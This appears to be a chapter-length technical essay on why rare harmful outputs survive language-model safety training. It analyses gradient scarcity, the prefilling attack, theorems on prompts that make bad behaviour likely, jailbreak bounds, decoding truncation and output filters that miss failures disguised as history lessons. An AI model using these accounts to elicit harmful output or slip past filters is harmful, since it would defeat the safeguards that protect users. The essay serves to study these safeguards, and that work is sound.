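The derivation assumes an exact gradient, which takes every possible output into account, but real training estimates the gradient from samples. At p = 10⁻⁶, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 sampled outputs contain no failures. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) used that many samples in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, where they trained a small model on 20,000 prompts with five answers each, in batches of 250 answers. At p = 10⁻⁶, about one batch in 4,000 would contain a failure.

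If all the good answers score the same, a batch without failures produces no update, because every score equals the average. If their scores differ, making the better answers more likely takes some probability away from everything else, including failures. Zhao and colleagues note that a bad answer that never appears in the samples can become less likely only indirectly, either in this way or because the model generalises from similar answers.

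Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for neural language models, the expected gradient from one prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The constant depends on the length of the answer and on the network. The theorem is general, but its bound is loose in the two-output example. The standard deviation there is about D√p, so the bound shrinks only as the cube root of p, while the actual slope shrinks in proportion to p.

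The theorem also applies to a prompt on which the model nearly always fails, because the rewards hardly vary there either. Model B fails every time on one narrow class of prompts, so reinforcement learning gets almost no signal from that class, however often its prompts come up. Using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low, nearly constant rewards in three of seven datasets. Reinforcement learning improved the answers to these prompts only a little.

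Adam does not solve this problem, even though it scales small gradients up. As Razin and colleagues point out, it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient remains negligible next to the others. The problem persisted in their experiments, which used Adam.

DPO avoids this problem for the answers in its dataset, because it trains on fixed pairs whether or not the model still produces the rejected answer. In the two-output example, DPO makes p fall roughly as t^(−1/λ). At λ = 0.1, reducing p tenfold increases the total number of steps by only about 26%. But a failure that occurs once in a million answers will seldom appear in pairs built from ordinary samples.

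### How many comparisons a rare context needs

The scarcity of rare cases also limits what a developer can learn from human feedback. Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a rare share f of contexts, or prompts, on which one of two reward functions is correct and the developer doesn't know which. The two functions agree on all other prompts. On a rare prompt, a comparison favours one particular answer with probability ½ + b if the first function is correct and ½ − b if the second is. On all other prompts, comparisons are coin flips. After n comparisons, any learning method has an expected loss, under at least one of the two functions, of at least

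(γ/4) · exp(−n · f · κ), where κ = 4b · atanh(2b)

Here γ is the loss from following the wrong function, averaged over all prompts, and κ measures how much information one comparison on a rare prompt gives. For b = 0.1, which means raters are right 60% of the time, κ is about 0.081. With f = 10⁻⁶, the exponent reaches −1 only at n ≈ 12 million. About 12 of those comparisons involve a rare prompt, and the rest give no information about which function is correct. At that frequency, the expected number of rare prompts among the 33,000 behind InstructGPT's reward model is 0.03.

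This bound gives a minimum failure probability, rather than showing only that failures remain possible. Suppose following the wrong function produces a failure on every rare prompt. With no comparisons, the failure probability averaged over traffic is at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 250 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Twelve million comparisons lower the guaranteed minimum to about 90 failures a day, and 40 million lower it to 10.

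Taken literally, Gaikwad's wording has raters favour the truly better answer 60% of the time under one reward function and 40% of the time under the other. If there are only two possible answers and the reward functions disagree about which is better, raters choose the same answer 60% of the time in both cases, so no number of comparisons would show which reward function is correct. The proof therefore needs the reading given above, in which the raters are unreliable but not misleading.

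The result also depends on how the developer finds prompts. Gaikwad shows that a developer with a tool that flags rare prompts can solve the problem by collecting labels only on flagged prompts and taking a majority vote. At b = 0.1, cutting the expected loss to a hundredth of γ takes about 230 labels. Finding the prompts to label still means screening about 230 million, but screening by machine is much cheaper than human comparison. A developer who can write such prompts deliberately doesn't need to screen at all. The 12 million figure therefore applies to failures that nobody knows how to look for, and only if feedback on common prompts carries no information about rare ones.

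### The harm horizon

A failure can also be rare because the model seldom starts down the path that leads to it. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation for the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Young assigns each complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1, and defines hₜ as the expected harm given the first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is then

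E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance is over the possible choices of token t, and the average is over the openings the model itself produces. If every choice of token t leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position provides no training signal.

The harm horizon is the smallest number of opening tokens that determines how harmful the whole answer will be. Young proves that positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient. Suppose an answer is harmful exactly when it begins with "Sure". Training then makes "Sure" less likely but leaves what follows it unchanged from the reference model. If the probability of "Sure" falls from 50% to one in a million, so does the failure probability. But an attacker who can start the answer with "Sure", which is called prefilling, gets the reference model's behaviour back.

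In this example, all answers that begin with "Sure" have the same harm score, so at the optimum, exponential reweighting multiplies them all by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal result of standard objectives and that better optimisation cannot fix it.

This conclusion is too strong if an answer can start badly and still recover. Suppose that after a harmful opening the reference model breaks off and refuses 0.1% of the time, that raters find such an answer acceptable, and that the reward gap divided by λ is 10. Reweighting multiplies the odds of recovery by about 22,000, so the optimal model would recover about 96% of the time. If a trained model doesn't recover, its training stopped short of that optimum. The gradient formula suggests a reason. It averages over openings the model produces, so once harmful openings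 are rare, the model is hardly trained to recover from them.

Young's more general bound covers this case. The gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of that position's harm information, which is the average variance in expected harm caused by the choice of token there. The signal therefore fades gradually instead of vanishing at a fixed point. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover from harmful openings taken from a separate source, so that training on recovery no longer depends on the model producing such openings itself. The penalty directly raises the log-odds of recovery, but it must be stronger the less likely the reference model is to recover.

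### Searching for the failures

Zhao and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole answers. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce the answers that the main model should avoid. The second model aims at a distribution proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(−s · r(x, y))

where π is the main model and s sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. This favours answers that score badly but that the main model is still relatively likely to give. Each update combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that directly lowers the log-probability of the bad answers found. In the two-output example, if the second model supplied a failure at every step and the extra term had a weight of 0.1, p would fall tenfold every 29 steps, no matter how small it already was.

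In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model DistilGPT2 on one prompt, "This man is a", with answers of at most two tokens. They counted an answer as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the answers were short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad one without sampling. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. Near the end, the main model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", while the second model was still finding rude endings for the same phrases.

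The larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. For the smaller model, rewards ran from about −7 to 7, and Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if its reward was below −5. For the larger model, rewards ran from about −10 to 10, and the threshold was −7. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so it made half as many updates as the standard methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between failures and average return (reward minus the KL penalty). It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, although that test used only ten prompts.

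These experiments studied failures more common than one in a million. For a related measure, Zhao and colleagues examined the worst 0.01% of answers in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger, choosing these shares so that the answers' rewards were similar to those of the failures. This suggests failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000, respectively.

The failures that remain in the two settings also seem to have different causes. In the smaller setting, the KL penalty had a strength of 0.2, so at the optimum the probability of an answer scoring −5 would fall by a factor of about 10¹¹ relative to an answer scoring 0. The failures that remain there are probably due to unfinished training. In the larger setting, the strength was 2, and an answer scoring −7 would keep about 3% of its relative probability. Some failures there may therefore remain even at the optimum, and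 RePULSe can make them rarer than that only by giving up some return, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder when the starting model is well trained, because a model that rarely fails gives the second model little to learn from. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that made twice as many updates.

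### What generalisation changes

The main objection to this argument is that neural networks generalise. In the setting of Mei and colleagues, every output on every prompt has its own adjustable score, so the scores for a prompt that never comes up in training never change. A language model instead uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to refuse a thousand common requests for dangerous instructions may well teach it to refuse a rare one it has never seen.

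Razin and colleagues found that on some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts before reinforcement learning achieved 96% of the reward achieved with supervised training on all of them. In a preliminary test, Zhao and colleagues compared an extra penalty on answers scoring below −3 with one restricted to answers below −5. The broader penalty reduced answers below −5 more, and they suspect generalisation was the reason. A developer may therefore do better by penalising common, mildly bad answers than by waiting for the worst ones to appear.

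Gaikwad's bound fails under this objection because it assumes that common prompts provide no information about rare ones. The 1/t law also no longer holds for each failure separately. The gradient formulas of Razin and colleagues and of Young still hold for networks with shared parameters, but they describe the signal from a given prompt or token position and, as Young acknowledges, signals from elsewhere can also change behaviour there.

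Generalisation doesn't necessarily stop the slowdown, because the common failures become rarer too. Suppose that any reduction in a common failure's log-odds carries over to a rare one at half strength. If training cuts the common failure a thousandfold, from 10% to 0.01%, the rare one falls by a factor of about 32, from one in a million to three in a hundred million, without being sampled. But if the common failure declines as 1/t, the rare one declines as 1/√t, and a further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many steps. A stronger carry-over would speed this up, but there would be almost no carry-over if the model learned only to recognise the wording of the common requests.

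DistilGPT2 also has shared parameters, and its probability of a bad answer still levelled off under standard training. This evidence comes from one prompt and a very small model, so it doesn't show how much generalisation to expect in a large one. A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability to an output. This is the only part of the argument that generalisation can't overturn, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the remaining failures are.

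## Theorems that a prompt can make a rare behaviour likely

A model that almost never fails on ordinary prompts may still fail almost every time on some other prompt, as model B does on one narrow class of prompts. Two theorems, from 2023 and 2024, give conditions under which a trained model has such a prompt, however small its average failure probability. Most of the disagreement about the theorems is over those conditions.

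### A coin tossed once

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, call their framework Behaviour Expectation Bounds. It starts with a function B that scores any sentence between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The behaviour score of a model P after a prompt s is the expected score of the next sentence:

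B_P(s) = E[B(s′)], with s′ drawn from P(· | s)

If every sentence scores either −1 or +1, the prompt's elicitation probability is (1 − B_P(s)) / 2, so B_P(s) = −0.99 means the model fails 99.5% of the time. This definition considers only the next sentence, so an answer that starts badly and then recovers is still a failure.

The central assumption is that the model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture of a bad component P₋ and a good component P₊:

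P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text)

The model generates text as if one random draw before the first word assigned the whole text to the bad writer, with small probability α, or otherwise to the good writer. Wolf and colleagues motivate this by noting that the training text came from many sources. Its distribution is therefore a weighted sum of the sources' distributions, and the sources can be sorted into a worse group and a better group.

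The bad component, P₋, must have an expected score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It must also be β-distinguishable from the good component, P₊, meaning that the expected KL divergence of P₋'s next-sentence distribution from P₊'s exceeds β, however much text P₋ has already generated. Roughly, a typical further sentence from P₋ is at least e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

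### Each sentence as evidence

A reader who sees a text from this mixture can work out which writer probably produced it, and the model's next-sentence probabilities follow the same arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Distinguishability makes the second factor large for some prompts. Over texts of n sentences written by P₋, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than βn. At least one text must reach the average, so there is a prompt that multiplies the odds by more than e^(βn). With α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 5, each sentence multiplies them by about 148:

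| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Probability of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.000022 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 5 | 72 | 98.6% |

Tests of this model with prompts of up to two sentences would show hardly any change, but after three more sentences the bad component would dominate.

All that remains is to turn odds into a behaviour score. If the bad component has weight w after the prompt, the model's score is a weighted average of the two components' scores. These differ by at most 2, so the model's score is at most 2(1 − w) above the bad component's, and 1 − w is less than e^(−βn)/α. Setting a tolerance ε and solving for n gives the length in Theorem 1. Some prompt of

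n = (1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

brings the score below γ + ε. (The argument given here needs only log 2. The published proof is slightly looser.)

For α = 10⁻⁹, β = 20 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.3 sentences, which rounds up to two. For log 1/α = 30 and β = 5, it gives about 7. Even with α = 10⁻³⁰⁰ and β = 20, it gives only 35.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts sampled from P₋ make the rare behaviour likely when used as prompts, provided that the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much. Let v be an upper limit on that variance. With v = 50 and β = 20, values they estimated for one model, a text of just over five sentences does this at least 90% of the time when α = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.01. However, the result is about texts from P₋, and nobody has direct access to P₋ in a real model.

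None of this changes the average. If users' prompts had the same distribution as the model's own text, the average weight of the bad component after a prompt would be

Σ P(s) · α · P₋(s)/P(s) = α

exactly what it was before. Prompts that raise the weight are balanced by prompts that lower it, because that is how Bayesian updating works. A low failure rate on typical prompts therefore gives no warning of a prompt on which the model nearly always fails.

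### What a lower failure probability buys

Under the theorem, making α ten times smaller lengthens the guaranteed prompt by 2.3/β sentences, which is about half a sentence at β = 5 and a ninth of a sentence at β = 20. To lengthen it by one sentence at β = 5, the developer must make α 148 times smaller. If α fell as 1/t, like the failure probability in the example with one good and one bad output, this would take 148 times as many training steps, while the attacker would only have to add one sentence.

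The theorem also combines neatly with the reweighting formula for KL-penalised training. Suppose the reference model is a mixture of this kind, and that answers from the bad component score D lower than all others on every prompt. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the bad component by exp(−D/λ) after each prompt, so a suitable prompt of n sentences brings them to at least

α/(1 − α) · exp(βn − D/λ)

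The reward gap and the prompt change the same exponent in opposite directions. Training adds D/(λβ) sentences to the guaranteed length. With D/λ = 50, which is enough to make a 1% failure negligible on ordinary prompts, it adds ten sentences at β = 5 and two and a half at β = 20. This is a favourable estimate of training's effect, because it assumes that the reward model scores answers to long and unusual prompts as reliably as answers to ordinary ones.

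The theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to make the behaviour likely, but shorter prompts may work too. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length might in theory protect a better-aligned model, because it needs a longer prompt. But to rely on such a limit, a developer would need a proof that no prompt within it succeeds.

The argument also requires the total evidence to grow without bound as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that β may shrink with prompt length, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If it shrinks faster, the argument no longer holds. Suppose the first sentence contributes 5 units of log-odds and each later one contributes half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 10, so a typical text from P₋, however long, multiplies the odds by at most about 22,000. Starting from α = 10⁻⁹, the bad component stays below 0.003%.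 In such a model, reducing α further would protect against that kind of text.

### Preset prompts, conversations and repeated samples

Developers often put a fixed text, called a system prompt or preset prompt, ahead of whatever the user writes. In the mixture model, a well-behaved preset text is evidence for P₊, and the user's text has to outweigh it. For a preset text of k sentences drawn from P₊, Theorem 2 adds

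(β′/β) · k + (√v/β) · √(k/δ) + 1

sentences to the length, where β′ limits how much evidence a sentence of good text provides on average and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. (The printed theorem also has log 1/δ where its proof uses log 1/ε.) With β = 20, β′ = 30, v = 50 and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence preset text raises the guaranteed length from 1.3 sentences to about 21.

This result needs stronger conditions than Theorem 1. For instance, every bad sentence must be more likely under P₋ than under P₊, whatever came before it. The theorem also assumes that the preset text is drawn at random from the good component, but developers choose theirs for a purpose, and a chosen text could carry far more evidence per sentence than a typical one.

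In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. A refusal is typical of P₊, so it makes another refusal more likely. Theorem 3 therefore requires more text from the user, roughly an extra β′/β sentences for every sentence of reply, plus a term for chance variation. With the same estimates and five replies of four sentences each, the guarantee needs at most about 12 sentences per user turn.

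Sampling n answers and returning the best one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt length. For 64 samples at β = 20, that is 0.2 sentences. The earlier calculation made a 64-sample filter look far more protective because it held the prompt fixed. If a prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer to 99.99%, all 64 samples are harmful 99.4% of the time, leaving even a perfect judge no harmless answer to return.

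### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat (2023). Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they made stand-ins by fine-tuning copies of the model, each on statements expressing one undesirable trait. They focused on two traits, low agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

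In the first experiment, the fine-tuned copy served as P₋ and the original chat model as P₊. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed above about 20 as the text grew, which gives β ≈ 20. For immigration it was a little over half as large. Adding a neutral opening lowered the divergence, but one bad sentence after that opening brought it back to about 20.

The estimate shows how different two models can be, not how quickly a prompt can make the chat model misbehave. If P₋ has weight α in a model P, then P(s) is at least α · P₋(s) for every text s, so the divergences of P₋ from P add up to at most log 1/α. A divergence of 20 at each of five sentences would therefore put the stand-in's weight in the chat model at no more than e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The chat model kept behaving well when it read the stand-in's text. Wolf and colleagues had chosen the text format with this in mind, because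 they needed a well-behaved model for P₊. The chat model's resistance is part of the reason the estimate is so large.

The second experiment used a stand-in trained on text in another format, and this time the chat model represented the whole mixture P. As the prompt grew, the chat model's distribution converged on the stand-in's. From how the divergence fell, Wolf and colleagues estimated that (log 1/α)/β was about 3 for agreeableness, so the theory predicts a turning point at around three sentences. They then sampled 32 answers after each sentence of ten prompts and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each answer was good or bad. After one sentence, every answer was good. The model's behaviour then deteriorated over roughly the predicted length, and a preset prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

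The experiments reported values of log 1/α between 18 and 30 and of β between 5 and 20. If the first range is accurate, α is between about 10⁻¹³ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling the unprompted model directly could not have confirmed values this small at the scale of these experiments. The estimates were calculated from the divergence at zero length, assuming that the two components have almost no text in common.

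Llama 2 13B without chat training had a β of only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would lower α and raise β. Suppose training cut α from 1% to one in a billion and raised β from 1.5 to 7.5. With ε = 0.01, the prompt length guaranteed to produce the bad behaviour would fall from about 7 sentences to 3.6, even though the behaviour had become rarer. The experiment didn't show this effect, however, because the model without chat training started to misbehave after a single sentence, sooner than the chat model.

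The experiment gives limited support to the mixture assumption. It shows that one chat model, after reading enough text of a certain character, continued in that character. A mixture would do so, but so would many other models, including some to which the theorem doesn't apply. The match between predicted and observed lengths is more specific evidence, though the prediction used a line fitted to the same chat model's behaviour on text from the same stand-in. Both traits concern attitudes, so the experiment did not test whether the same thing happens with, say, instructions for a weapon, where the model also needs knowledge that it may lack. Llama 2 is also several generations old, and its α and β are no guide to the values in current models.

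### Models that the theorem does not cover

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic offered a counterexample. A model writes "A" 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it writes "C" if nothing came before and "B" otherwise. Only "C" is bad. The model can be split into a component that always writes "A" and a component of weight 0.2 that writes "C" first and "B" after that. The two components never write the same thing, so their divergence is infinite and they are distinguishable for any β. Yet no prompt makes "C" more likely than 20%.

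The critic withdrew the example after another reader pointed out that it violates the condition on γ. The bad component has to be bad after every prompt, and the one in the example is harmless after the first sentence. The critic had read the condition as requiring only that some prompt brings out bad behaviour, which is closer to what people usually mean when they call a model capable of a behaviour.

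A more damaging example is model A, which ignores its prompt and writes each sentence independently, with a one-in-a-million chance that the sentence is bad. It can always fail, and its bad sentences may be perfectly recognisable, but no prompt can change its failure probability.

Model A violates the mixture assumption because its failures occur independently, while the theorem requires them to come from a common component, P₋. With scores of −1 and +1, any admissible P₋ would write a bad sentence more than half the time, whatever came before. If P₋ had weight α, at least half the sentences would be bad in at least α/2 of the model's ten-sentence texts. In model A, the share of such texts is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁸, so α could be no more than 5 × 10⁻²⁸. The limit drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for twenty-sentence texts and keeps falling as the texts get longer, so no fixed positive α is possible.

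Real language models don't ignore their prompts, but certain parts of a prompt could have little effect on a model's behaviour. In that case, a longer prompt would not necessarily provide more evidence.

The third example is a model that can switch between a good and a bad character partway through a text. Suppose it switches from good to bad after one in a billion good sentences, and back to good after 30% of bad ones. The next sentence then has at most a 70% chance of being bad, however long and bad the prompt is. If the model switched back after 99% of bad sentences, the maximum would be 1%.

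The theorem doesn't apply to this model, though which premise fails depends on how one splits the model. If the bad component can return to good behaviour, it is not bad after every prompt. If it can't, the model produces the component's long texts too rarely, because the chance of staying bad for n sentences shrinks as 0.7ⁿ and eventually falls below what any fixed α requires. Part of the theorem's practical message still holds, since a prompt that raises a failure probability from one in a billion to 1% makes the failure ten million times as likely. But the example shows that recovery limits how likely a prompt can make the failure, and that this limit doesn't depend on α. Training a model to recover from harmful openings, as Young proposed, would lower the limit.

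After withdrawing the first counterexample, the critic still thought the theorem showed very little, because if bad behaviour is always possible and one can always add evidence for it, enough evidence will of course make it likely. Another commenter was kinder, saying that the result makes precise an argument people had made informally about chatbots and personas. Both seem right. The qualitative conclusion is close to the assumptions, but the logarithm adds something by showing how little a developer gains from reducing α if the assumptions hold.

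### Why a "finite probability" is not enough

In the abstract of the ICML 2024 version, Wolf and colleagues state the result, within the limits of their framework, for any behaviour that has a "finite probability" (one above zero) of occurring. A reader who misses the qualification about the framework would conclude that a positive probability is enough.

The proof needs the probability to belong to a component of the model that stays bad after every prompt and that further text keeps distinguishing from the rest of the model. If any nonzero probability were enough, the theorem would cover everything that any model with a softmax could write, and it would also cover model A, for which it is false.

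The argument from training sources doesn't establish this. Every text has a source, but hardly any source is bad after every possible prompt. A forum known for insults also contains polite replies and questions about graphics cards. Sorting sources into two groups guarantees that one group is worse on average, which is much weaker than being bad after every prompt.

Wolf and colleagues' second argument is based on the model's internal representations. In Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a simple classifier could distinguish good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. They use this separation to derive an approximate split of the next-token distribution into a good part and a bad part. However, the weights of this split change with context, while the theorem requires a single α for whole texts. Model A could have equally separable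 representations that have no effect on the text it generates.

### Safe and harmful zones

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible* without assuming a mixture. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. Changing only the query may change the answer. For a harmful concept, they sort the possible answers into harmful, safe and unrelated.

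The paper's first theorem limits the average distance between a model's answers before preference training and those in the world that produced its training text. This limit can give a minimum probability of harmful answers. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of answers. If the average distance over all prompts is at most 0.02 and a tenth of the prompts concern harmful concepts, the average over those prompts is at most 0.2. If the world answers those prompts harmfully at least 90% of the time, the pretrained model must do so at least 70% of the time on average. If only one prompt in a hundred concerns a harmful concept, the limit is 2, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

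The second theorem, headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is about the model after preference training. With n possible answers, the model's response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. All such lists form a shape called a simplex, which for three answers is a triangle. Su and colleagues choose a threshold τ and divide the simplex into a harmful zone, where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least τ, and a safe zone, where the total is lower. A query jailbreaks the model if it brings the output into the harmful zone, which means its elicitation probability is at least τ. They want τ to be very small because an attacker who can try again needs only 1/τ attempts on average.

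The attacker in the theorem can rewrite the query and so move the output by a distance ε towards the harmful zone. The only models that escape are those whose output for the plain, direct prompt lies deeper in the safe zone than that. Call this region R. The proof then limits the chance that training puts a model in R:

1. Measure R as a share V of the whole simplex, with every point counting equally.
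2. Let K be the highest density that training gives to any point in R, relative to an even spread over the simplex.
3. Training then puts a model in R with a probability of at most K · V, so the chance of a successful jailbreak is at least 1 − K · V.

When most answers are harmful and τ is small, V is minute. Su and colleagues approximate it with a normal curve as 1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, h is the number of harmful answers and

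a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)τ) / √((n − 1)τ(1 − τ))

For 100 answers, 50 of them harmful, with τ = 0.1 and no movement by the attacker, the formula gives a of about 13 and V of about 10⁻³⁹. The exact share is around 3 × 10⁻²⁴, so the approximation is poor this far into the tail and makes jailbreaks look more certain than they are. Either way, a model picked uniformly at random from the simplex would practically never be safe.

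But developers use preference training to concentrate models in the safe region, which means a large K, rather than picking them evenly from the simplex. If training puts a model in R 99.9% of the time, K · V is at least 0.999, and the guaranteed chance of a jailbreak is at most 0.1%. If training always succeeds, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. Su and colleagues state in words that the result holds as long as training doesn't concentrate the model in an extremely safe area, but we want to find out whether it does.

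The probability in this theorem is also, unusually, over models rather than outputs or prompts, as if developers repeated the whole training process and drew one result. The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability of eliciting the behaviour from a particular released model, or establish that a jailbreak exists for it.

### Which assumption does the work

Su and colleagues assume that preference training does not eliminate the harmful answers acquired in pretraining. This assumption already contains their weakest conclusion, that harmful answers remain possible. It is safe if it means only that those answers keep a nonzero probability, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

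The assumption that harmful answers have nonzero probability does not imply that some query raises that probability to τ. A model that gives harmful answers a total probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ after every query satisfies the assumption, yet no query jailbreaks it. The argument needs another premise to get from a nonzero probability to one above τ.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about the attacker. Su and colleagues introduce ε as a limit on the attacker's power, but a limit alone can't prove that an attack succeeds. The proof also needs the attacker to be able to move the full distance ε toward the harmful zone. If distance is total variation and ε is at least τ, success follows immediately, because shifting a probability of τ onto harmful answers takes any output into the harmful zone. With τ = 1%, an attacker who can always shift one percentage point of probability always succeeds,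 however the model was trained. Since τ is supposed to be very small, ε ≥ τ is the natural case. For a model like A, however, ε is zero and rewriting the query has no effect.

The rest of the argument relies on the number of possible answers, which is a poor guide to their probability. Su and colleagues argue that there are more ways to phrase a harmful answer than any hand-made collection of safe answers can match. Even so, a model can give one refusal a probability of 99.99% and share the rest among a billion harmful texts. Safe answers also don't have to come from a hand-made collection, because a model that has learned to refuse can phrase its refusals in very many ways.

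In their slides, Su and colleagues limit the impossibility result to "current RLHF-based safety alignment", which is more cautious than the theorem's heading. They blame the KL penalty in particular, because it ties the trained model to a reference model that still gives harmful answers. Their remedy, E-RLHF, changes the penalty for harmful prompts so that it compares the trained model's answer with the reference model's answer to a safer version of the prompt, such as one with an added instruction to follow ethical standards.

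Using a safer version of the prompt lowers the reference probability of a failure in the reweighting formula. If the reference model fails on 1% of attempts with the original prompt and 0.01% with the safer version, the floor on the failure probability after training falls about a hundredfold but stays above zero.

Su and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method on a publicly available, supervised fine-tuned model. It made the model more resistant to every attack they tried. The average attack success rate fell to 36.95% on HarmBench and 20.89% on the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, both of which are collections of harmful requests. These rates are far too high to be explained by occasional sampling of rare harmful outputs that remain in the model's support. All the tests also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so every token in the harmful text they counted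 was the one the model rated most probable at that step.

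## Ways to reach exactly zero

Greedy decoding gives almost every text a probability of exactly zero because it leaves only one possible answer to each prompt. The harmful answers that Su and colleagues counted were among those that remained possible. A developer can easily produce zeros by breaking a premise behind the theorems: that every token keeps some probability, that the system must return one of the model's answers, that penalties are finite, or that the model matches the statistics of its training text. It is much harder to ensure that the failures are among the outputs with zero probability.

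### Truncated decoding

The sampling program can exclude most of the vocabulary. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k = 1. With k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,000, only one in 10⁶⁰⁰ of all 200-token texts remains possible.

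The decoder deletes every text that contains at least one low-ranked token, including failures that need a run of words that never follow each other in real text. Fluent instructions for a weapon contain few low-ranked tokens after the opening, so their probability depends mostly on whether the decoder keeps the opening.

Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request by starting with "I" and refusing 96% of the time, and by starting with "Sure" and complying the other 4%. Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 keeps only "I", so the failure probability is exactly zero. If a small change of wording lowers "I" to 94%, the decoder also keeps "Sure", and the failure probability rises to 6%. If another prompt raises "Sure" to 96%, the decoder removes "I" and failure is certain. Top-k sampling with k = 50 would probably keep both openings in all three cases.

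Truncation can also make failures more common. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and with a refusal the rest of the time, starting with "I" 35% of the time and "Sorry" 25%. Plain sampling fails on 40% of attempts, but greedy decoding fails on all of them because the refusals split their probability between two words. Under greedy decoding every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0 or 1, so every model fails the way model B does, and nobody can tell from the decoder's settings which prompts will fail. The zeros also last only while the developer controls the decoder, since anyone who can download the model can switch to plain sampling and recover the answers that truncation excluded.

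### Approved answers

A developer can instead decide in advance what the system may output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to any question that neither the database nor the calculator can answer. If the database entries are correct and the calculator works, the system's probability of giving a false answer is zero.

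Restricting a language model to a list of approved answers can eliminate failures only if the list also specifies which questions each answer fits. "Yes, you can take both" is correct for some combinations of medicines and dangerous for others, so a model choosing from an unpaired list can still pick the wrong answer. Matching questions to answers exactly removes that risk, but it makes the language model unnecessary, and the system can't help with questions its developers didn't foresee.

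The calculator can answer more questions than the database because a rule determines the right answer to every sum, including sums nobody has written down. A system can therefore reach a failure probability of exactly zero without a fixed list wherever someone can write a complete rule for correctness. Nobody has such a rule for medical advice, or for whether explaining some piece of chemistry would help a poisoner.

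### Filters and their miss rates

An output filter reads the model's answer and replaces it with a refusal if it looks bad. Let p be the failure probability without the filter, and let m be its miss rate, the chance that it passes an answer given that the answer is a failure. Then

P(a failure reaches the user) = P(failure) · P(filter passes it | failure) = p · m

If the model fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and m = 1% of those failures get through, one answer in a million is a failure that gets through. If m is zero, no failures get through, even though the model still fails with probability p.

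The formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, but m has to be the miss rate on the failures this model produces. Suppose a model produces 100 failures per million answers, of which 99 are blatant and one is disguised as a history lesson. The filter catches all but the disguised one, so m is 1% and one failure per million gets through. The developer then trains the model with a reward model that relies on the same signs as the filter, and the blatant failures disappear. The failure probability p falls a hundredfold, but m rises to 100% because the filter misses every remaining failure, so one per million still gets through. Multiplying the new p by the old m would wrongly give one in a hundred million.

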